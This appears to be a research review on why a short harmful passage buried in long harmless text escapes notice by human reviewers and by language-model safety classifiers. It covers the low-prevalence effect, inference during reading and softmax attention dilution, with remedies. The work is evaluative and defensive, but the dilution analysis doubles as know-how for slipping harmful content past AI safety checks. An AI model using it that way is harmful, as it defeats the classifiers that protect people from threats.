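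The comprehension scores somewhat overstate how much more related words harm understanding than unrelated ones. Each question had six possible answers, and one of the wrong ones was a related word that had interrupted the story. A reader might choose it because it looked familiar, without having misunderstood the story. The unrelated words didn't appear among the answers, so readers couldn't make the same mistake with them. The reading times don't have this problem, but they show extra harm from related words only in older people.

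In *The disruptive – and beneficial – effects of distraction on older adults' cognitive performance*, Weeks and Hasher (2014) describe a puzzle that provides better evidence that people take in the meaning of words they are trying to ignore. The task is to find one word that connects "ship", "outer" and "crawl" (the answer is "space") while ignoring other words on the screen. Older adults did worse when the other words suggested a wrong meaning, as "ocean" does for "ship", and better when they suggested the answer, as "rocket" does. These participants said they hadn't looked at the distracting words.

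Duchek, Balota and Thessing (1998) used a version of the same reading task in *Inhibition of visual and conceptual information during reading* and found that susceptibility to distraction increased with age and with the severity of dementia. Among Connelly and colleagues' older participants, those with smaller vocabularies slowed down more, and vocabulary accounted for 30% of the variation in the first experiment. Vocabulary made no reliable difference among the younger participants.

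### Television, music and other people's conversations

A larger body of research looks at distractions outside the text. Shen (2025), in *Distractions in digital reading*, combined 124 experiments from 32 studies and found that distraction lowered reading comprehension by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.89). Television and music each lowered it by 0.82 and instant messaging by 0.30, although the differences between types of distraction weren't statistically significant.

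The average is a poor guide to any single case, because 88% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The average loss was 0.81 in experiments that compared different people, but 0.32 in those that tested the same people with and without distraction. Despite the title, participants read from paper in 84 of the 124 experiments. None of Shen's categories covers irrelevant material within the text, so the figure of 0.64 measures the loss from reading while something else is going on and may not apply to filler.

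An earlier meta-analysis by Vasilev and colleagues found a smaller loss, 0.26, when people read while trying to ignore speech. To study how readers cope with it, Zhang and Miller (2026), in *I'm trying to read here!*, tracked the eye movements of 59 undergraduates reading short passages, either in silence or with an audiobook playing. With the audiobook on, the students' eyes stopped about 50 times per passage instead of 44, and a slightly larger share of those stops went back over earlier text.

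Re-reading seems to protect comprehension. Zhang and Miller cite several experiments in which background speech led to more re-reading but no loss of understanding, and one in which understanding suffered only when readers couldn't re-read. Rey found that seductive details did more damage in studies with a time limit, probably because readers had less chance to go back. Someone who can take their time checking a long letter may therefore do much better than someone who has to check fifty in a morning.

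### Connecting a purpose to a later action

In all these experiments, the important point appears openly somewhere in the text. But a writer's purpose can also emerge only when the reader connects two passages that are harmless separately. Suppose the neighbour mentions on page one that he is sick of seeing a blue car in his space. On page five, after discussing the drains and the summer party, he asks which nights the car's owner will be away. Neither remark is a threat, and a reader who doesn't connect them has no reason to worry.

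Psychologists study such connections with the inconsistency paradigm, in which a character in a story does something that conflicts with a trait or goal described earlier. *Children’s comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* describes the best-known example, from a 1993 paper by Albrecht and O'Brien. The story says that Mary is a strict vegetarian, and a few sentences later she orders a cheeseburger and fries. The filler sentences in between are meant to draw the reader's attention away from her diet. Other people read a version in which nothing conflicts with the order, and the researchers compare how long each group spends reading the sentence about it.

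People read the sentence more slowly when it conflicts with what came before. *Learning from texts* treats this as evidence that the earlier information becomes active again, since a reader who had forgotten Mary's diet would have no reason to slow down. According to Richter and Singer (2017), such a conflict can force readers to change their mental picture of the story instead of just adding to it.

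One current explanation is the RI-Val model by O'Brien and Cook, which *Validation of illustrated texts* summarises. It has three processes, all of them automatic:

1. The words a person is reading activate related information, either from earlier in the text or from general knowledge.
2. The reader links this information to the new words wherever the concepts overlap.
3. The reader checks whether the linked pieces fit together.

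The check relies on simple feature matching and may not work out how the pieces relate to each other, which would also explain why "Moses" gets through. The model could also explain why related distractors do harm. According to *Knowledge revision processes during reading*, irrelevant, false or outdated information can also become active if it overlaps with what the person is reading.

If activation depends on overlap, filler should be most likely to keep readers from connecting two passages when the passages have little in common. Albrecht and Myers tested this in 1995 with stories in which a character has an urgent task and later goes to bed without doing it. Readers slowed down at the conflict if the story had just repeated a detail from the scene that introduced the task. Without that reminder, they tended not to slow down. In the neighbour's letter, mentioning the blue car again on page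 five might be enough to remind the reader of the complaint.

A person can hesitate over a sentence without being able to say what is wrong with it, so slower reading doesn't necessarily mean that the reader has recognised a purpose. These stories also state the trait or goal outright, so the reader only has to remember it. The filler is only a few sentences long, much shorter than the pages of filler in a long letter.

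Researchers long disputed whether readers infer unstated purposes. In *Inference During Reading* (1992), McKoon and Ratcliff argued for a minimalist view, in which readers make only the inferences that connect nearby sentences or rest on information that comes to mind quickly and easily, unless they have a special reason to do more. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso replied in *Constructing Inferences During Narrative Text Comprehension* (1994) that readers constantly look for explanations. Readers want to know why a character does something and why the writer mentions it, so they routinely infer the larger goals behind an action. On this view, a reader would immediately wonder why the neighbour wants to know about those nights. On the minimalist view, the reader would move on because the question fits with the sentences around it.

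The result with Mary's cheeseburger seems to favour Graesser and colleagues. Her order fits the sentences just before it, so a reader who checked only those would find nothing wrong. But the minimalist view also lets readers use information that comes to mind easily, and the description of Mary, the main character, as a strict vegetarian may well do so. The results from Albrecht and Myers suit the minimalists better, because a reader who was always looking for explanations should have noticed the unfinished task without a reminder. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as easily available, which neither side could settle in advance.

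The two sides disagree less about readers who aren't trying to understand the whole text. McKoon and Ratcliff accepted that people infer much more when they have a reason to. Graesser and colleagues accepted that people stop looking for explanations when they lack the background knowledge or when their task, such as checking spelling, doesn't require them to follow the meaning. Neither theory predicts that someone proofreading the neighbour's letter would ask why he wants to know which nights the blue car's owner is away.

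## How people miss rare targets in scans, email and contracts

People who check things for a living usually find nothing wrong. In breast cancer screening, about three in every thousand mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) show cancer. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target, such as a tumour or a weapon. When prevalence is low, people miss a larger share of the targets. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

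### The same cancers, read twice

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether the effect occurs in a working hospital. They gave fictitious names to 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, then added them to the normal workload of a screening service over nine months. This raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours. Prevalence in this session was 50%, and the radiologists knew it was an experiment.

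| | Normal work (about 1% with cancer) | Test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. In normal work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the test session, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible.

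The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real. But a false alarm in the clinic sends a healthy woman for further tests, while one in the test session had no such consequence, so the radiologists may have flagged more cases in the test session. An experiment that varied only prevalence would be hard to design, because radiologists would notice at once if even 10% of their screening patients had cancer, and reading thousands of healthy mammograms in a laboratory would take far too long.

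### Seeing less well and being less ready to say yes

A radiologist might miss more cancers because they have become worse at telling tumours from healthy tissue, or because they now want stronger evidence before they flag anything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that every case gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. Cases with a target give more evidence on average than cases without one, but the two groups overlap, so the observer has to set a threshold and report a target whenever the evidence exceeds it. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the two groups, and the criterion (c) is the position of the threshold.

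Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the usual formulas, in which the hit rate is the share of targets that the observer flags:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who guesses has a d' of 0. A positive c means a bias towards saying no. The same formulas work for a safety classifier, with unsafe recall as the hit rate.

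Here is an invented observer before and after two different changes:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Less ready to say yes | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sees less well | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, z is 0.5 for the hit rate and −1.5 for the false-alarm rate, so d' = 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, the same as before, and c = −0.5 × (0.5 − 1.5) = 0.5. The observer misses 31% of targets after either change, so the false-alarm rate is needed to tell which one happened.

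The low-prevalence effect is mostly a drop in people's readiness to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, didn't reliably change. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

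The mammography results fit this pattern only partly. The rates that Evans and colleagues report give a c of about −0.28 in the test session and 0.16 in normal work, so the radiologists were less ready to say yes in normal work. But d' was also lower there, at 1.37 compared with 1.79 in the test session. If only the criterion had moved, false alarms should have fallen to about 10%, or 5 of the 50 healthy cases, but the radiologists flagged 10. The difference could easily be chance, and rates pooled over many readers give only a rough d'.

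Schwark and colleagues (2012), in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, suggest that rarity makes people reluctant to say yes because they try to make about as many misses as false alarms. Suppose a baggage screener sees 1,000 bags, ten of which contain a weapon, and gets 10% of each kind wrong, making one miss and 99 false alarms. To make the two numbers match, the screener has to flag bags much less readily, and will then miss a larger share of the weapons.

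People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. In the standard account, an observer has one threshold for calling an object a target and another for ending the search, and rarity can shift both. Someone checking letters would then be more likely to stop before page five, and more likely to judge the tyre sentence harmless if they did read it.

### Attempts to reduce the effect

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. The effect persisted when people were made to wait before answering, filmed, or shown which parts of the display they hadn't looked at yet. Having two people search has produced mixed results. Asking people to pick the object that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there, eliminated the effect, but at an airport this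 would mean stopping every passenger. The effect came back when other researchers also asked whether the chosen object was a target.

Two methods did help people find more targets. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a long run of mostly empty displays with a short burst in which half the displays had a target and people learned after each answer whether they were right. Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that they had missed a target in 20% of the cases they had correctly called empty. Peltier and Becker (2017) point out in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that both methods also increased false alarms, which suggests that people had become more willing to say yes without getting better at spotting targets.

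Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task instead of grouping them in a burst. Students looked for a letter T among shapes like an L, and 10% of the displays contained a T. In one block, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T, into the 250 ordinary ones. The program circled the T in these extra displays in red after the student answered. Students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays during this block, and a burst worked about as well.

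The benefit was limited to targets that resembled the probes. In later experiments students looked for either a T or an O, and when every probe contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. In the last experiment, 80% of the probes contained one letter and 20% the other. The hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the common probe letter, but the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other letter wasn't significant. Eye tracking showed that the difference arose because students looked first at shapes resembling the common letter, such as round shapes after many probes with an O. If a company planted test threats among the messages its moderators check, the moderators might likewise get better only at detecting threats that resemble the test ones.

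Probes didn't raise false alarms, which stayed around 2% or lower. This is encouraging, but few people mistake an L for a T, and false alarms were so rare that Becker and colleagues couldn't calculate d' or c. False alarms did rise in the 2007 burst experiment, where people searched baggage for guns and knives. Probes may also raise them in harder tasks, such as judging whether a remark is a threat.

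Employers could also choose people who search better. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that five measures together explained more than half the variation in how well the students found rare targets. These included visual working memory, vigilance and performance when targets were common. Students who did well on such tests found more targets without raising more false alarms, and generally searched for longer.

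### Rare malicious email

The same effect can occur with text. In an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018), which *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* reviews, three groups of people classified emails as malicious or legitimate. Malicious messages made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the emails, depending on the group, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Each person handled 300 emails, so someone in the 1% group saw only about three attacks, and the result depends on averaging over many people.

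Sawyer and Hancock conclude that a better spam filter makes people more likely to fall for the attacks that reach the inbox, because those attacks are rarer. The total number of successful attacks can still fall. To illustrate with the radiologists' percentages, if a filter cuts the attacks reaching an inbox from 50 to 10 and the share that people fall for rises from 12% to 30%, successful attacks drop from six to three.

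Counting successful attacks doesn't show whether people judge email badly or are simply too trusting. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* (Kleitman, Law and Kay, 2018) therefore measured both how often people fell for phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to obtain private information) and how often they binned genuine email. In the study, 150 students rated how malicious each of 40 phishing and genuine emails seemed and chose whether to keep it, bin it or find out more. Falling for phishing and binning genuine email were distinct, consistent tendencies. The experiment didn't vary how common phishing was, so it can't show whether people miss more of it when it is rare.

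### Clauses that nobody read

The best-known evidence that people overlook things in long documents comes from a study in which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited students to join NameDrop, a fake social network that the students believed was real. One of its terms of service, quoted in Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, required users to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the company. Another clause allowed the site to share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Of the 543 students, 93% accepted the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

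Most of the students probably read very little of the text, so this does not prove that people overlook absurd words in dull text. According to Fortune (2016), 74% skipped the site's privacy policy completely. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, enough to read about 210 words at an ordinary speed of about 250 words a minute. Students who felt overloaded with information read less, and many described such policies as a nuisance that delayed them in getting to the site.

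The students who declined spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who agreed. Perhaps they read far enough to find something they disliked, or perhaps cautious people both read more and decline more often. About 7% declined and only 2% noticed the planted clauses, so if both figures cover the same students, at least 5% declined without noticing the clauses and must have had another reason.

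People can miss a problem in a clause because they didn't read the clause or because they read it and didn't notice the problem. People who fall for the Moses illusion, for example, have read the wrong name without noticing it. We can't tell from the NameDrop figures how many students read the clause about their first-born child without noticing the problem. To find out, an experimenter would have to record where people looked and test only those whose eyes had reached the clause.

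In *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019), Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues distinguish two ways that screeners miss a target in an image. They either never look at it, or look at it but don't recognise it. In one study the paper reviews, practice made people much better at recognising targets, but no more likely to look at them. Both failures were common in the eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues. Without probes, students never looked at the target in 17.8% of the displays that had one, and looked at it but missed it in roughly another 14%.

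The two failures need different remedies. A shorter contract or a sign-up page that makes the terms harder to skip might help someone who stops reading. Obar later argued that service providers share the blame, because they design their sign-up pages to hurry people past the terms. Someone who reads every word and still misses the clause is more likely to benefit from having a specific question in mind.

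### When rarity makes people see more threats

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time, and asked whether each person was a threat. The faces ranged from very threatening to not threatening. For half the students, the share from the threatening end fell from 50% to 6% during the session. These students began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless, while the others kept the same standard.

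The same thing happened with written material. Another 84 students decided whether to approve proposals for scientific studies, which averaged 25 words. In one borderline proposal, researchers would give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% for one group, those students began to reject more of the borderline ones. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. In a version with blue and purple dots, it persisted even when they told people to be consistent and paid them for doing so.

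In signal detection terms, the criterion moved towards "yes", whereas the low-prevalence effect moves it towards "no". Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference largely to what people know about how common targets are. Someone who answers "no" almost every time and is repeatedly told they are right learns that targets are rare. Without feedback, the same person may wonder whether they are being too strict. Radiologists get no immediate feedback at work, but they already know that cancer is rare. It also matters how clear the standard is, since most people agree on what a gun looks like, but the line between ethical and unethical research is much less clear.

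Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted people further towards "no" in experiments that gave feedback after every answer. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, asked a large group of online volunteers to judge images of skin lesions. Rarity made them more reluctant to say yes when they got feedback, and slightly but not significantly more willing when they didn't.

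Lyu and colleagues tested 25 novices on images of white blood cells, some of them a kind associated with leukaemia. When those cells became rarer, the group that did the feedback half first shifted strongly towards "no" while feedback lasted, but hardly changed afterwards, when c went from 0.89 to 0.91. These people had already become strict during the first half, though, so they may have stayed that way. Experts showed the same pattern, but smaller. Concept change seems the weaker and less consistent of the two effects, especially when people search for a definite object.

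Threats in letters probably fall somewhere between guns and unethical proposals. A moderator who knows that threats are rare might let "you will find your tyres flat in the morning" pass. Another, who gets no feedback and doesn't know how many threats to expect, might start to read a complaint about the bins as a threat.

### Rare across many texts, or small within one

Low prevalence and dilution are easy to confuse because both make a target scarce. Prevalence is the percentage of cases in a series that contain the target, while dilution reduces the target's share of a single text. Suppose 1,000 letters arrive and ten of them consist entirely of the tyre threat. Prevalence is 1%, and the threat makes up 100% of each letter that contains it. If instead all 1,000 letters are 3,000 words long and include the threat, prevalence is 100% and the threat makes up 0.5% of each letter.

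The experiments on rarity vary only how often a case contains a target. Evans and colleagues used the same mammograms in both settings, so each tumour took up the same proportion of its image in both. In the NameDrop experiment, the clause about the first-born child was a small part of a long document, and the students had presumably never seen one like it in any other contract. The experiment used only one version of the terms, so it can't show whether the clause's small size or its rarity mattered more.

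The low-prevalence effect depends on expectations that people bring to a case or build up over many cases. A safety classifier that judges each text separately and doesn't learn while in use carries nothing over from the texts it has just checked. How readily it labels a text "unsafe" depends on its training and on the threshold its developers set. If it flags the tyre sentence alone but misses it among 3,000 harmless words, the rarity of threats in the texts it checked earlier can't be the reason.

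The distinction is less clear for human readers, because a person might judge a long letter sentence by sentence. The tyre threat would then be one case in about 200, and after several pages about drains and bin collections the reader could come to expect nothing worse. That would be a low-prevalence effect within a single text. To test for it, an experimenter could put the threat at different points in the letter and check whether readers become less ready to call a sentence threatening as they read more harmless ones.

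## Why attention to a short passage shrinks as text is added

A short passage can lose influence over a language model's output as text is added, because the attention weights on the earlier tokens must add up to one at each step. Every added token therefore takes some weight from the rest. The tyre threat would lose weight in this way even in a model that had learned nothing about how rare threats are.

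### The softmax formula

An attention head first gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it is to the current one, and softmax then turns the scores into weights. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, write the formula like this:

weight of token i = exp(eᵢ/θ) ÷ [exp(e₁/θ) + exp(e₂/θ) + … + exp(eₙ/θ)]

Here eᵢ is the score of token i, n is the number of tokens, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every term positive and magnifies differences between scores. The temperature θ is normally 1, and lowering it magnifies the differences further.

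Suppose one token in the tyre sentence scores 8 more than every other token in the letter, and the others all score the same. That token's attention weight among N tokens is exp(8) ÷ [exp(8) + N − 1], and exp(8) is about 2,981. Among 256 tokens, its weight is 2,981 ÷ 3,236, or about 0.92. Among 32,768 tokens, its weight is about 0.08, although its score hasn't changed.

To hold half the weight, the token must have as much weight as all the others combined, so exp(advantage) must equal N − 1. It therefore needs an advantage of ln(N − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm.

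| Tokens in the text | Weight with an advantage of 8 | Advantage needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.92 | 5.5 |
| 4,096 (about the length of the neighbour's letter) | 0.42 | 8.3 |
| 32,768 | 0.08 | 10.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 13.8 |

The required advantage grows slowly, by about 0.7 each time the text doubles in length. The example also exaggerates the problem by giving the threat only one relevant token. A fifteen-word sentence has perhaps 20 tokens, and if each had an advantage of 8, together they would receive about 65% of the attention weight in a text of 32,768 tokens.

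In another respect the example understates the problem, because the scores of irrelevant tokens vary, and a few will be high by chance. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove that the relevant token's weight still falls to zero if its score stays fixed while the number of randomly scored tokens grows. They also show that the required score still grows with ln N, and is higher by an amount that depends on how much the other scores vary. For example, if they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the relevant token has to beat their average by about 2 more than the table shows.

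### What the dispersion theorem proves

A model could in principle avoid this problem by giving the relevant token a higher score in longer texts, but Veličković and colleagues prove that an ordinary model can't keep raising that score indefinitely.

The first part assumes that all scores lie between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum, separated by a spread δ. A token gets the most weight when it has the maximum score and all the others have the minimum, and even then its weight can't exceed exp(δ/θ) ÷ n. Since δ and θ are fixed, this limit shrinks towards zero as n grows, however relevant the token is.

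The second part shows that the scores in a standard model do have such bounds. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors lie within a bounded region. The layers that process each token separately are continuous functions, which map one closed, bounded region to another. Attention takes weighted averages, and an average of points can't lie outside the region that surrounds them. The queries and keys from which a head computes its scores are therefore bounded, and so are the scores, however long the text is.

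The theorem can't be used to predict the length at which a trained model will fail. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two small open models from Google as the models processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the average spread across attention heads was 5.69, which limits any single token to about 7% of the weight in a text of that length. But the widest spread was 14.78, and for that head the limit doesn't fall below 100% until the text passes 2.6 million tokens. The theorem therefore allows some heads in an ordinary model to focus sharply on one token of a long letter.

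A small weight also doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, because a faint signal from the threat might still decide the verdict if nothing else in the letter points towards "safe".

In practice, though, accuracy can start to fall early. Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% on sets of 16 to 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. They then lowered the temperature whenever the weights were too evenly spread, but this raised accuracy on the two larger set sizes only to 57.7% and 14.0%. Lowering the temperature shifts weight toward the item with the highest score, so it has limited value when that item is the wrong one.

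### Scaling the scores and cutting weights to zero

If the required advantage grows with the logarithm of the text's length, one remedy is to make the scores grow at the same rate. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by s × ln n before applying softmax, where n is the text's length and s is a number that each head learns. He chose the logarithm after an experiment in which a model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for every text length up to 1,024 tokens, and the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve.

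In the worked example, s could be set so that nothing changes at 256 tokens. At 32,768 tokens the multiplier would then be 1.875, which turns the advantage of 8 into 15 and raises the weight at that length from 0.08 to 0.99. A token with an advantage of only 4 would still fade, from 0.18 at 256 tokens to 0.05 at 32,768. In general, a token keeps its weight as the text grows only if its advantage over every other token is more than 1/s, so a threat that barely stands out from the text around it would gain little.

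Nakanishi hid a seven-digit number in texts up to about ten times as long as those in training. The model with scaled scores usually found it, while the ordinary model failed on all but short texts. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because he also changed how both models encoded the positions of tokens, without retraining them. That change made the ordinary model perform worse even on short texts. Switching a model to scaled scores after training helped much less than training with them from the start.

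Sparse attention gives irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replace softmax with a family of functions called entmax. In the simplest version, a token's weight is its score minus a threshold, or zero if the score is below the threshold. The function sets the threshold so that the weights add up to one. If one token scores 8 and all the others score 0, the threshold is 7, and the token gets a weight of 1 whether there are 256 others or a million.

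A relevant token may also fall below the threshold, in which case that head gives it no attention. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore added a version in which each head learns to rescale its scores according to the text and its length. They trained models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested them on finding a hidden item in longer texts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

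| Type of attention | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 99.4 | 94.2 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Scores scaled with log n | 99.8 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 75.2 |
| Sparse | 99.8 | 89.0 | 21.6 | 1.2 |
| Sparse with learned rescaling | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.4 |

Plain sparse attention did almost as badly as softmax at 16,000 tokens, so giving some tokens exactly zero weight evidently wasn't enough. Vasylenko and colleagues explain that scores spread out as a text gets longer, which can make sparse attention too selective unless something corrects for it. On a harder version of the test, the best method found only 25.4% of the items at 8,000 tokens.

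### Finding one document among ten thousand

These experiments used small models and artificial tasks. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues tested the same ideas on realistic searches in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (July 2026). They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to process a question together with a whole collection of documents and output the identifying code of the document that answers it. The training collections had 256 documents, and the largest test collections had 10,000, or about a million tokens.

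They compared BlockSearch with a dense retriever, a standard search system that represents each document as a single vector and compares it with the question. It was built from the same base model. They also tried four changes to BlockSearch:

- a length-aware sink, which adds a learned constant to the bottom of the softmax formula so that a head with no good match can pass on less information
- scores scaled with log N, as Nakanishi proposed, where N is now the number of documents
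- document-level sparse attention, in which the model ranks the documents at layer 16 and later layers use only the top 256
- scaled scores and document-level sparse attention together

The table gives the percentage of questions for which the top answer was right, on two standard collections of questions. (Some figures in the paper's text differ from its table by up to two points.)

| | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 500 documents | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
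|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 95.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 0.5 |
| With sink | 96.5 | 2.5 | 95.0 | 1.0 |
| With scaled scores | 95.5 | 16.5 | 96.5 | 56.8 |
| With top 256 documents | 96.0 | 18.8 | 98.2 | 78.5 |
| With both | 95.5 | 20.5 | 97.5 | 72.5 |
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 79.5 |

The dense retriever scores each document separately, so extra documents can't dilute its attention to the right one. Its steep fall on MS MARCO must come from having more plausible wrong answers to choose from, which the researchers had deliberately put in the collections. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, tested without extra training, fell by a similar amount, from 95.0% to 16.2%. HotpotQA gives clearer evidence of an attention problem, because there the dense retriever still got 79.5% right with 10,000 documents, while BlockSearch got almost nothing right until the researchers changed its attention.

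In one layer of BlockSearch, the share of attention output that came from the right document fell on MS MARCO from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000. The layer's total attention output shrank by only about a third, because content from the wrong documents replaced content from the right one. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, although the model answered only 18.8% correctly. With 10,000 documents, the share of questions for which a head ranked the right document first fell to 8%.

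Gollapudi and colleagues call the problem attention dilution, but judging from their figures, the larger number of documents explains only part of it. In the six heads that did most of the searching, the right document's share of the attention fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, which means its odds fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents accounts for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of about 140 arose because the right document's score fell relative to the others. The worked example doesn't include this second effect, because it keeps the relevant token's advantage fixed at 8.

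This helps explain why some changes worked better than others. The sink reduces every token's weight by the same proportion, so it can't improve the right document's position relative to the rest. Scaling the scores helped, but with 10,000 documents, the right one still received only about 2% of the attention in those heads. Keeping only the top 256 removed most of the competing documents, and the right one was among those kept for 96% of MS MARCO questions.

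The combined method also beat the dense retriever on LIMIT, a test with questions such as "Who likes Joshua Trees?" and thousands of short biographies. With 10,000 biographies, the combined method got 13.5% right and the dense retriever got 2.9%. The combined method got 50.1% right with only 46 biographies, and its accuracy was still falling as the collection grew.

A safety check is harder than a search in one way and probably easier in another. It is harder because a search question tells the model fairly precisely what to find, whereas a safety classifier has to notice any kind of harm. But a paragraph about bin collections is nothing like a threat, so it should compete for attention less than a document that almost answers a search question. Attention measured inside safety classifiers is more direct evidence of what happens to a harmful passage than results from searches.

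### When the model can find the evidence and still gets the answer wrong

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that finding the right passage is only part of the difficulty. If they are right, better attention alone would not solve the problem. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the information needed and the question. In separate runs, they asked the model to copy out the information and the question word for word.

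The researchers report that the accuracy of five models fell by between 13.9% and 85% even though the models could retrieve the evidence. Both ends of that range match results for the two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which were the only models they tested on copying. The clearest case is Llama on the general knowledge questions. It copied 97% of them perfectly with or without 30,000 tokens of essays in between, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. In other cases copying also got worse, so retrieval wasn't always perfect.

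A model that can copy a passage perfectly when asked may still give it too little weight when solving the problem. Du and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments to remove the distraction. They first replaced the essays with blank space, then moved the blank space in front of the information so that the question came right after the information. In the third experiment, they masked the filler so that the model's attention covered only the information and the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

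| Task | Essays in between | Blank space in between | Blank space first | Masked filler in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Word problems in arithmetic | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| General knowledge | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Programming | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

The masked condition is the most informative because it differs from the short problem only in the distance between the information and the question. Masked tokens don't enter the softmax, so they can't take weight from other tokens. Llama still lost about 20 to 50 points, and Mistral lost between 8 and 34.

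Training may explain why distance matters. According to Mohsin and colleagues, models get little training in connecting words that are far apart. In one large collection of training text, cut into pieces of 2,048 tokens, fewer than 20% of the token pairs were more than 1,024 tokens apart. Du and colleagues also suspect training is the cause.

Putting the blank space first removes the distance, but blank tokens still take up some attention weight. The losses in that condition could therefore come from attention being spread over more tokens, while those in the masked condition could come from distance, and the phrase "length alone" covers both effects. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but the same pattern across two models and four tasks is unlikely to be chance.

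Larger models were less affected. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the arithmetic problems and none on adding numbers, and Gemini 2.0 did better on the arithmetic problems than it had without the blank space. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current ones.

Du and colleagues' remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence, then start again with a new prompt containing only that evidence and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it achieved with no filler. It also improved GPT-4o's answers to questions about long collections of documents by up to 4 points. But the researchers found that the method made the open models worse on those collections because they often recited the wrong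 material.

The equivalent for a safety check would be to ask a model to copy out anything in the letter that might be a threat, and then to judge those sentences separately. But the model would have to partly recognise a threat to copy it. The first step could include doubtful sentences, since an extra complaint about the drains would do little harm, but any threat left out would never reach the second step.

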